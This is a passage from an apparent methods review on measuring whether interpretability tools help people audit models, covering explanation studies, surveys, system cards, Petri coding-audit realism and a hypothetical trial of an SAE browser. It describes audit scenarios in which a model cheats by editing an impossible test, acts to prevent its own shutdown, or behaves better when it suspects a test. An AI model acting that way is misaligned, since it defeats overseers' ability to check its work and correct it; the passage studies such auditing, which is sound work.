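The score saved the analysts time, but adding explanations used up some of the time saved and did not significantly reduce losses. Analysts did about as well with randomly chosen facts as with real explanations. They could tell the difference, rating the information in the placebo conditions much lower, but this had no visible effect on their results.

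Accuracy is a poor measure here. An analyst who approved every transaction would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts in any condition. If frauds and legitimate purchases had the same average value, this strategy would have cost the shop about 13% of possible revenue, a larger loss than in any condition in the table. Among the conditions tested, LIME had the highest accuracy and the largest loss, although the differences in loss could be due to chance.

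Analysts could also escalate a purchase instead of accepting or declining it, and the researchers added ten minutes to the decision time for each escalation. The score reduced escalations from 5.9% of purchases to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that it saved on average. An experiment that only let analysts accept or decline could not have measured this effect.

### Which changes altered the conclusion

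Neither Jesus and colleagues nor Amarasinghe and colleagues established that explanations improve decisions once analysts have the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues say that their conclusions differ drastically from those of the earlier study. They report that it found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues wrote that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The results differ more clearly on the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by almost 6 in the second.

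The different fraud rates explain only part of this. If p is the share of purchases that are fraudulent, then

accuracy = p × (share of frauds caught) + (1 − p) × (share of legitimate purchases approved)

At the realistic fraud rate (p = 15%), the first study's error rates would give an accuracy of about 77% with details only, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations. Analysts would then have been more accurate with any of the three explanation methods than unaided, instead of less accurate. But they would still have done worst with the score alone, which improved accuracy in the second study. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect about 15% fraud might also have behaved differently when half the purchases were fraudulent. Chance could explain some of the difference too, as there were 200 purchases per condition.

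The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The clearest new finding came from the placebo conditions, where explanations with meaningless content led to similar decisions. The order of the conditions complicates this comparison, because the analysts saw SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, and may have learned to ignore explanations by then.

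The analysts' opinions also depended on what they were asked. In the first study, which asked about the explanations themselves, they liked LIME least. In the second, which asked about their confidence and the information they had, they rated it highest. Both studies used the same three people, so different tastes among participants can't explain the change.

In interviews after the second study, the analysts said explanations helped them see where to look. They wanted more context, such as how the highlighted facts related to their past decisions. They also suggested using explanations to rearrange the screen so that the important details came first, whereas the tested explanations added six items to a page they still had to read.

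These studies only partly match the developer's situation. A fraud analyst reviews purchases in about a minute each, and someone eventually finds out which ones were fraudulent. The developer may have days for a single investigation and may never learn the full answer. She would have time for an explanation that takes long to read, if it contains new information.

### What data scientists say about their tools

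Surveys can cover more people and more kinds of work than such experiments, but they usually record what people believe about a tool. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) combined both approaches. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, watched 11 others use two interpretability tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197 more. One tool was a Python package for SHAP, and the other was a type of model designed to show how each input contributes to its output.

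Watching people work can reveal mistakes they wouldn't report in a questionnaire. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the 2020 study as evidence that practitioners are sometimes enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand and misuse. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 people in industry and described how interpretability fits into an organisation's work as its staff plan, build and use models. Such interviews show which needs a test should represent, but not whether a tool meets them.

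Moshkovitz and colleagues provide a more recent picture. They asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. The percentages in their paper correspond to these counts:

| Answer | People (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Explanations helped significantly or moderately | 26 |
| Chose the method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 18 |
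| Chose it because it was popular | 16 |
| Chose it because of rigorous research | 10 |
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Conducted a user study | 4 |
| Did not check whether explanations matched the model, or assumed that they did | 8 |
| Did not know how to check the quality of explanations | 15 |
| Had trouble fitting explanations into their workflow | 13 |

At least seven people must have said both that explanations helped and that they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. They may still be right that the explanations helped. Someone who uses an explanation to find a bug and then fixes it has good evidence that the explanation was useful, even if she can't judge explanations in general. But comparing explanations with expert knowledge, one of the checks in the table, can mislead people who are looking for unexpected faults, because an explanation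 that correctly shows a model relying on something absurd will disagree with the expert.

The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge. Twenty-four of the 34 respondents had used methods that score the importance of input features, so the survey is better evidence about tools like SHAP than about SAEs or activation oracles. It also included no question about what respondents would have used instead.

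The same paper suggests why so few better tests exist. The researchers used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It labeled 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as including a user study. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22, so the percentages are approximate. The count excluded conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

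Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers should settle what explanations are for and how to evaluate them before producing many more methods. They consider the objection that theory often follows practice in machine learning, as it did in deep learning. They reply that early deep learning had clear measures of progress, such as more accurate predictions, while explainability does not. The fraud studies partly support their argument, since even two teams working with the same shop and analysts chose different measures of a good decision.

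### Developers' reports on their own models

Language model companies now try internals-based tools on models before release and describe some results in system cards. This is closer to the developer's situation than any experiment with students or online workers, because the auditors know the model, nobody planted the behaviour, and the findings can affect a release.

However, these reports are seriously limited as evidence of uplift because they usually come from the companies that made the tools and seldom include a comparison group. A case study shows that a tool can contribute to an investigation. To estimate how often it does, a reader would also need to know how many investigations used the tool without success and how many auditors found the same cause by other means.

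People could check the finding about the Russian replies by inspecting the malformed training data, though they might have found that data without the tool. Claims about what a model believed are harder to confirm because there may be no faulty data to inspect.

Barez and colleagues note that it is unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internal mechanisms are suitable and sufficient for the critical failures that other existing methods handle poorly. Even many successful case studies would leave this question open if each auditor could also read transcripts, vary prompts and search the data, and nobody recorded what the auditors found in those ways first. A shortage of case studies is therefore probably not the main reason for the uncertainty.

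When interpretability tools are used to monitor a product, how much compute they need can matter more than whether they find something new. A linear probe needs little extra compute because the assistant already computes the activations. A separate language model used as a classifier has to process the conversation again, which takes far more compute. A probe can therefore be worth using even if it is less accurate.

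Suppose a company has a million conversations a day and uses a probe to choose 2% of them for a language-model classifier, which then reads 20,000 conversations instead of a million. If the probe catches 90% of the harmful conversations and the classifier recognises 95% of those, together they catch about 86%. The classifier alone would catch 95% if it were equally reliable on all the harmful conversations. These figures are invented, but a company would have to measure this trade-off.

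### Coding audits that resemble real use

An audit can also be unrealistic in ways the model can detect. If the model then behaves better than usual, its answers will mislead even a careful auditor. This would weaken the black-box baseline in the cases where supporters of internals-based tools expect those tools to be most useful. How much an internals-based tool can add therefore depends partly on how good the black-box audit is.

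Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, worked on this problem using Petri, the automated auditing program used in *AuditBench*. By default, Petri generates the whole setting of a test, including the system prompt, software tools and code that the audited model works on. They gave Petri a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt.

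They measured the effect with a *realism win rate*. A language model judge compares a transcript of an audit with a transcript of real use and picks the more realistic one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit. It would be about 50% if the judge couldn't tell them apart.

The main test used five scenarios about reward hacking, with ten audits of each. A user asks for a bug fix and says not to change the tests, but one test is impossible to pass honestly. The audited model can admit the problem or cheat, for example by editing the test. The researchers compared each audit with 25 transcripts of the first author's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The real materials raised the average win rate, the share of comparisons in which an audit fooled the judge, from 4.6% to 32.8%.

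Asking a judge to rate one transcript at a time is simpler than asking it to compare two, but the judge sometimes rated real conversations as obvious tests. Counting how often a model says it is being tested misses models that notice without saying so. Comparing an audit transcript with a real one reduces both problems, though the result depends on which real transcripts are used. One person's coding sessions are a narrow sample, and they involve less serious matters than many audits, which may make the audits easier to spot.

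The win rate also measures only indirectly what a model would notice. The judge is told that one of its two transcripts is a test and can compare them. The audited model sees only its own conversation and isn't told whether it is a test, so it may be fooled more often than the judge. But a more capable model might notice signs that this judge missed.

Greater realism did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. In a repeat with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, the rate rose slightly, but with wide error bars. The earlier audits may have given about the right answer despite looking artificial. Alternatively, neither version may have been realistic enough. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when almost certain that it is in real use.

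Some scenarios look like tests more because of their content than their setting. When a model learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent this, adding real materials alone left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials as well raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests. Auditors may therefore be unable to make rare and dangerous situations look ordinary.

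The researchers had less success with ordinary chat. Giving Petri examples of real users' messages to imitate in tests for flattery didn't make its messages much more realistic. Tests for political slant would probably face the same difficulty, because they also depend on messages that sound like a real user's. The developer of the slanted assistant could instead start from questions her users have asked, if she has permission to use them.

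## How to set up a fair comparison

Suppose a company wants to know whether an SAE browser would help its engineers find a hidden bias in a chat model. The browser is a program that shows which SAE features are active on a text, with a label for each. The company, its study and the figures about them are invented, but researchers face the same choices in real studies.

### The claim and the faults

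"The browser helps with audits" is too vague to test. A better claim is that engineers who debug chat models for a living correctly diagnose an unknown bias more often in one working day with the browser and their usual tools than with their usual tools alone. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) recommends naming the audience because different people can act on different things. For example, an engineer needs an explanation of a model's errors, while a policymaker needs a summary of the whole system. Even researchers who care about practical use can neglect this step. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, reviewers flagged 21.8% of the submitted papers as not actionable enough.

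The company should also decide in advance what result would count against the browser, such as a 95% confidence interval that rules out a gain of more than five points. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls for interpretability methods to produce falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims. It is reasonable to hold claims about the methods to the same standard.

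Next, the company needs models with biases. It trains biases into some models, using several training recipes, and also uses ordinary models in which experiments like CHIVE's have established what triggers a bias. It includes a few models with no known bias as well, because otherwise a tool that made engineers report more biases of every kind would look better than it is.

The answer key can be wrong. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested agents on explaining parts of language models, using published expert explanations as the right answers. Experts had described one part as attending to the previous token. In 150 other texts, the previous token got the highest attention score only 42% of the time, so an agent that disagreed with the experts had some justification. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, had also apparently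 memorised the published findings on at least one task. The company should therefore use unpublished faults, and accept a diagnosis that isn't in the key if an experiment confirms it. *AuditBench* acknowledges a similar difficulty, since its models kept some odd behaviours they had before the test behaviours were planted, and an agent could find one of those instead.

Planted models also need a check for side effects. *AuditBench* reports that three models retrained on corrected data kept 95.4% of the original model's ability to follow instructions. But the models sometimes made up facts, such as their own number of parameters, and an engineer could waste time investigating these.

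### Six groups of engineers

The company assigns engineers at random to six groups. All of them can chat with the model.

| Group | What it has besides chat | Why the company includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Nothing | To measure what engineers can do without help |
| Black-box tool | A program that writes and runs many varied prompts | To see whether better prompting is enough |
| Data search | A search engine for the training data | To see whether engineers can find the source directly |
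| SAE browser | The browser | To measure the gain over chat alone |
| Combined | The browser and the best alternative | To measure what the browser adds to good tools |
| Placebo | A browser with shuffled labels | To see whether the content of the labels matters |

The best alternative is either the black-box tool or the data search, whichever did better in a pilot study on other models. If the company chose between them using the main results, it would tend to pick the luckier tool, which would make the browser look worse by comparison.

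The main comparison is between the combined group and the group with only the best alternative, because that difference is the browser's uplift for a well-equipped engineer. Six groups allow 15 pairwise comparisons. At the 5% level, these would produce 0.75 false positives on average if no tool had any effect, so the company has to name its main comparison before it sees the data.

Recent proposals differ on how strong the baselines should be. Orgad and colleagues criticise comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve", and ask for comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues define a tool's debugging utility as the probability that people fix an error with an explanation minus the probability that they fix it without one. Their example baselines are random directions, principal components, individual neurons and linear probes.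 A researcher could follow Barez and colleagues' advice without finding out whether a few good prompts would have been enough.

The placebo browser shows the same features as the real one, but the company has shuffled the labels, so a feature that responds to tax law might be labeled "French cooking". Each feature keeps its wrong label throughout, because labels that changed from text to text would reveal the shuffling. Even with meaningless labels, an engineer can get ideas for new topics to ask about or keep looking for longer. If the placebo helps as much as the real browser, a printed list of topics might work just as well. This is realistic, since the fraud analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study did about as well with randomly chosen facts as with real explanations.

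A placebo can also do harm by sending engineers after false leads. If the real browser beats the placebo by 15 points but does no better than chat alone, the gap measures the damage done by wrong labels. The company therefore also has to compare the placebo group with the chat-only group. At the end, it asks everyone with a browser whether they think the labels were genuine. If most guess correctly, differences in effort or enthusiasm might explain part of the result.

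As a related check, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends running a method on cases where it should fail, such as a random model or scrambled labels, and verifying that its results get worse.

### Equal effort, one outcome

Every group gets one working day for each model and two hours of training. The chat-only group spends its two hours learning how to vary prompts, because if it got no training, the study would partly measure the effect of training.

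Researchers also spend the same number of days improving each tool beforehand, on practice models that don't appear in the test. If the black-box tool comes with a language model that writes prompts, the browser also gets one to choose texts and summarise the active features. *AuditBench* reports much of its tuning, including 11 thresholds for filtering SAE features and 15 for the logit lens. Readers can use such a record to compare how much work went into each tool, as long as researchers also keep one for the baseline.

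The groups also have to stay separate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, warns that people in a control group may use publicly available AI tools after hours or get information from other participants. An engineer in the chat-only group could download a public SAE or ask a colleague about the browser. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends monitoring whether people follow the rules, fixing the model version, and choosing the unit of randomisation to suit how people interact. The company might therefore assign whole teams to a group instead of individuals. This limits leaks between groups but requires more people, because members of a team tend to get similar results.

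*STREAM* says that incentives may dramatically affect performance, so the company pays a bonus for a correct diagnosis and deducts part of it for a false alarm.

Each engineer submits one diagnosis at the end of the day, stating what the model is biased about, in which direction, and what triggers the bias, or reports that the model seems fine. Barez and colleagues distinguish this kind of identification task from an intervention task, in which people propose a fix and researchers test whether it works. Testing fixes would be closer to the engineers' job, but it takes longer, so the company tests them only for a random sample of diagnoses.

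Two graders score every diagnosis without knowing which group it came from. Somebody first removes phrases such as "feature 4,211", which would reveal that the engineer had a browser. The company reports how often the graders agree, adjusted for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each grader accepts half of the diagnoses and they agree on 90%, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.8.

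Engineers rate the tools before they learn whether they were right. The ratings are a secondary outcome that may help predict whether people will keep using the browser.

The company also records how much time engineers spend. Suppose they succeed 35% of the time with chat alone and 50% of the time with the browser, which takes four hours to learn. For a single eight-hour audit, the browser takes 24 hours of work per correct diagnosis ((8 + 4) / 0.5), compared with about 23 hours for chat alone (8 / 0.35). Over two audits, the browser's figure falls to 20 hours ((16 + 4) / (2 × 0.5)). The browser is therefore slightly less efficient than chat for someone who does one audit and more efficient for someone who does them regularly, not counting the work of training the SAE.

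### How many people the study needs

Let p₁ be the success rate without the tool, p₂ the success rate with it, and p̄ the average of the two. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% *power*, which means that the study would detect a difference of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 35% to 50%, p̄ is 0.425 and the formula gives

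n = (1.370 + 0.580)² / 0.15² ≈ 170

With six groups, the company would need about 1,020 engineers.

| Success without the tool | Success with the tool | Significance level | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 82% | 5% | 16 |
| 35% | 50% | 5% | 170 |
| 50% | 60% | 5% | 390 |
| 35% | 50% | 0.5% | 290 |

With 16 people per group, the study could reliably detect a rise from 35% only if it reached at least about 82%, an improvement few tools achieve. The formula slightly underestimates the rise needed for groups this small. If the study found no difference, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 33 points worse to 33 points better. With 170 people per group, it would run from about 10 points worse to 10 points better.

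Strong baselines leave smaller gains, which take more people to detect, as the row with 50% and 60% shows. This gives researchers with small budgets an unfortunate incentive to compare the tool with a weak baseline, because they are then more likely to get a significant result.

The last row uses the stricter significance level that *Principles and Guidelines* sets for novel causal claims. That level would reduce false positives, but the company would need 1,740 engineers.

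Leaks between groups also increase the number of participants a study needs. If a fifth of the chat-only group secretly used the browser and benefited as much as the people given it, the chat-only success rate would rise from 35% to 38%. The apparent gain would then fall from 15 points to 12, and the study would need about 270 people per group to detect it.

Testing more engineers can't make up for testing too few biases. Suppose the browser's effect varies from one bias to another with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the company tests ten biases. Even with an unlimited number of engineers, the average effect on biases of this kind would be uncertain by about 14 points either way. With 40 biases, the uncertainty falls to about six points. Brunswik's complaint about sampling people but not situations matters in practice because a study with hundreds of engineers and one hidden bias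 can produce a precise answer only about that bias.

### Repeated runs on the same models

Ten runs of an investigator agent on one model provide less evidence than one run on each of ten models. The effective number of independent runs is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per model, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same model. If ρ is 0, every run counts in full. If ρ is 1, all runs on a model have the same result and the repeats add nothing.

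Each overall success rate in *AuditBench* comes from 16 runs on each of 56 models. If ρ were 0.5, which is only an illustrative value, these 896 runs would be worth

896 / (1 + 15 × 0.5) ≈ 105

independent runs. The 95% margin of error for the 35.5% success rate with chat alone would then be about nine points, not the three that 896 independent runs would give.

Under the same assumption, four runs per model would be equivalent to about 90 independent runs, and repeating runs on the same 56 models could never be equivalent to more than 112. Four runs on each of 112 models would be equivalent to about 179, with half as many runs as *AuditBench* used. Adding models is usually better than repeating runs, although making another model with a planted behaviour takes more resources than running an agent again.

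The calculation is too pessimistic for comparisons between tools, because researchers tested every set of tools on the same models. A hard model lowers the success rate with every tool, so much of the difference in difficulty cancels out when researchers subtract one tool's result from another's on each model. The remaining variation comes from differences in a tool's effect between models. The calculation is also too optimistic in one respect, because the 56 models share only 14 behaviours and so aren't fully independent.

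### Letting each engineer use both tools

In a *crossover design*, each participant uses both tools, half of them in one order and half in the other. Some engineers are simply better auditors, and comparing each engineer with herself removes this source of noise. The total number of people needed is roughly

N(crossover) = N(separate groups) × (1 − r) / 2

where r is the correlation between a person's two results. For the comparison between 35% and 50%, separate groups need 340 people in total. If r is 0.5, a crossover needs about 85 people, who do two audits each.

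The saving depends on people not taking anything useful from the first audit into the second. Practice alone is harmless if it raises everybody's second result by the same amount, because each tool comes second half of the time. But learning from only one of the tools biases the result. Suppose an engineer who starts with the browser sees features about politics, so she asks about politics in her next audit, when she has only chat. If success with chat is 35% for people who use it first and 45% for people who use it second, the average is 40%. If success with the browser is 50% in either order, its gain looks like 10 points, although it is 15 when compared with people who hadn't yet used the browser.

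Using a different kind of bias for the second audit helps more than a longer break, which does little because a good engineer remembers a useful idea. The company can also compare only the first audits as a check, though with far less statistical power. Lincroft and colleagues used separate groups in the PatchLens study so that what people learned with one tool wouldn't affect their results with the other. The DimSteer study used a crossover, so people who started with the sliders could later type the sliders' labels into the chat box.

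A crossover makes sense for the company's main comparison if engineers are scarce, but not for the placebo. An engineer who has used the real browser would probably recognise the fake one. Agents that start each run with no memory of earlier runs don't have this problem.

### Spotting faults in published studies

Readers of a published comparison can look for the same problems. The table lists five common faults that they can often spot in the methods section.

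| Fault | How it shows in the paper | What a better paper reports |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned baseline | Many settings for the tool but one prompt for the baseline | Similar time and numbers of attempts for both |
| Tuning on test cases | The same models or prompts in development and in the results | Separate results for cases the researchers hadn't used before |
| Tool users barred from prompting | Instructions to rely on the tool, or no group with both | A group with the tool and the best alternative |
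| Ratings as the main outcome | An abstract about what users preferred, with no success rate | Success by a criterion fixed in advance |
| Negative result without serious elicitation | Default settings, brief training, fixed inputs | A list of attempts to make the tool work, with confidence intervals |

An untuned baseline can be hard to spot because papers rarely report how long anyone spent on the prompt. The prompt's text is usually the best clue. If it is a single sentence that a reader could improve in a minute, the baseline is probably weak.

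Tuning on test cases matters less if a paper gives results for every case. *AuditBench* names the behaviours it used for development and gives each tool's success rate on every model, so readers can leave out the 12 models with those behaviours and recalculate the averages. Lan and colleagues recommend testing on random or complete samples and reporting the cases where a method failed, which also makes it harder to select flattering examples.

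Telling people to rely on the tool, as the DimSteer study did, is a mistake only if the paper presents the tool's score as the benefit users would get from adding the tool.

Negative results deserve as much suspicion as positive ones. A tool can appear to have no benefit because nobody learned to use it or because the study was too small, and a non-significant result looks the same in either case. *STREAM* says that reports should make clear what an uplift experiment does and doesn't have the power to show. Barez and colleagues want the wording of a negative result to match what was searched, for example "no deception circuit was found" among a specified set of components instead of "no deception circuit exists". Likewise, the company should report that its engineers gained nothing measurable from this browser after two hours of training, not that SAEs are useless for audits.

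### When a cheap proxy will do

The company could replace the engineers with investigator agents, or skip audits and ask a language model to rate how informative each tool's output looks. Either proxy is acceptable for choosing between tools once researchers have checked that it ranks them in about the same order as the real task does.

To check this, the company would test several tools on both the proxy and the real task, using biases that it hadn't used to develop the proxy. Five tools can be ranked in 120 orders, so the two rankings would match exactly by chance less than 1% of the time, and would match with at most one neighbouring pair swapped about 4% of the time. With three tools, an exact match would happen by chance one time in six, so it would be weak evidence. These figures hold only if the ranking on the real task is reliable, which requires enough people per tool.

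The test also has to include the kinds of tool the company wants to compare, because a proxy could rank black-box tools correctly but overrate SAEs. The tool-to-agent gap in *AuditBench* shows how misleading low-effort checks can be.

A correlation between a proxy's scores and people's scores on individual items doesn't show whether the proxy ranks tools correctly. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes a method for stating in words the objectives that a model's training rewarded. To check whether people can interpret these objectives, the researchers had a language model use each one to score responses. Its scores had a correlation of 0.497 with 400 judgements from 15 online workers. The researchers conclude that their check partly captures how interpretable the objectives are, which seems fair, since the model's scores account for about a quarter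 of the variation in people's scores. A proxy with this correlation could still rank tools well if its errors were random, because they would average out over many judgements, but it would rank them badly if its errors consistently favoured one kind of tool.

Haklay and colleagues propose a proxy that needs no expert answers. It tests descriptions of a model's components by checking whether components described as having similar functions are interchangeable in practice. This avoids subjective answer keys and memorised results, though the researchers call it only an initial step. The proxy checks whether a description is accurate, so somebody would still have to show that tools that give more accurate descriptions help engineers more.

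Because developers can end up optimising tools for the proxy, the company should repeat the check after any major change to the tools, the agent or the model.

### The case against large studies

The full study would be very expensive. A single eight-hour audit by each of 1,020 engineers would take more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of one person's working time. Few companies have that many people who can audit a language model, and those people have other work. Online volunteers are easier to find, but a study of volunteers would answer a different question.

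Studies of dangerous uses of AI have the same difficulty, even though governments and large companies care a great deal about the results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies of whether AI helps people with tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some had 8, 10, 57 or 100 participants, and the paper describes the ten-person study as underpowered. Small studies can still detect very large effects. The study of 57 novices reported that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate.

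*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that statistical power and formal hypothesis testing don't make sense for uplift studies. The researchers reached this conclusion after trying to run volunteers through a test protocol. They prefer a detailed description of how AI changes what people do, because regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. This is good advice for an early study of the browser, since watching six engineers use it for a day would probably reveal more about how to improve it than a success rate would. But the company eventually has to decide whether to give its engineers the browser, and a description of six people can't show how often it helps.

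Models also change quickly. *Principles and Guidelines* cites interviews with 16 experts who had run trials of how AI affects people's performance. They reported problems with evolving models, changes in what participants could do without the AI under test, and differences in how well people used AI. By the time the company finishes a year-long study, its engineers may be auditing a different model with better black-box tools. Fixing the model's version makes the result easier to interpret, but it may be out of date by the time it is published.

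Lan and colleagues answer similar objections to having any standards at all. Critics say standards could stifle creativity, or that the field is too young and changes too fast to have them. Lan and colleagues propose minimal guidelines that researchers can debate and revise, and warn against treating a passed checklist as proof of quality. Orgad and colleagues also accept that exploratory work has value before anyone can use it. Neither group asks every paper on SAEs to include a trial with engineers, and it would be a mistake to, because a paper that claims only to have found a feature doesn't need one.

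A company that does want to know about uplift can spend much less. Agents could run all six conditions on many models to find the best alternative and remove obvious faults from the browser. Engineers would then do only the main comparison, as a crossover, plus a smaller, separate test of the placebo. If the company could recruit only 30 engineers, it should report the confidence interval and keep the biases, instructions and grading rules for the next study. Another company could repeat the test on a newer model and combine the results, as long as it also updated the black-box tools.
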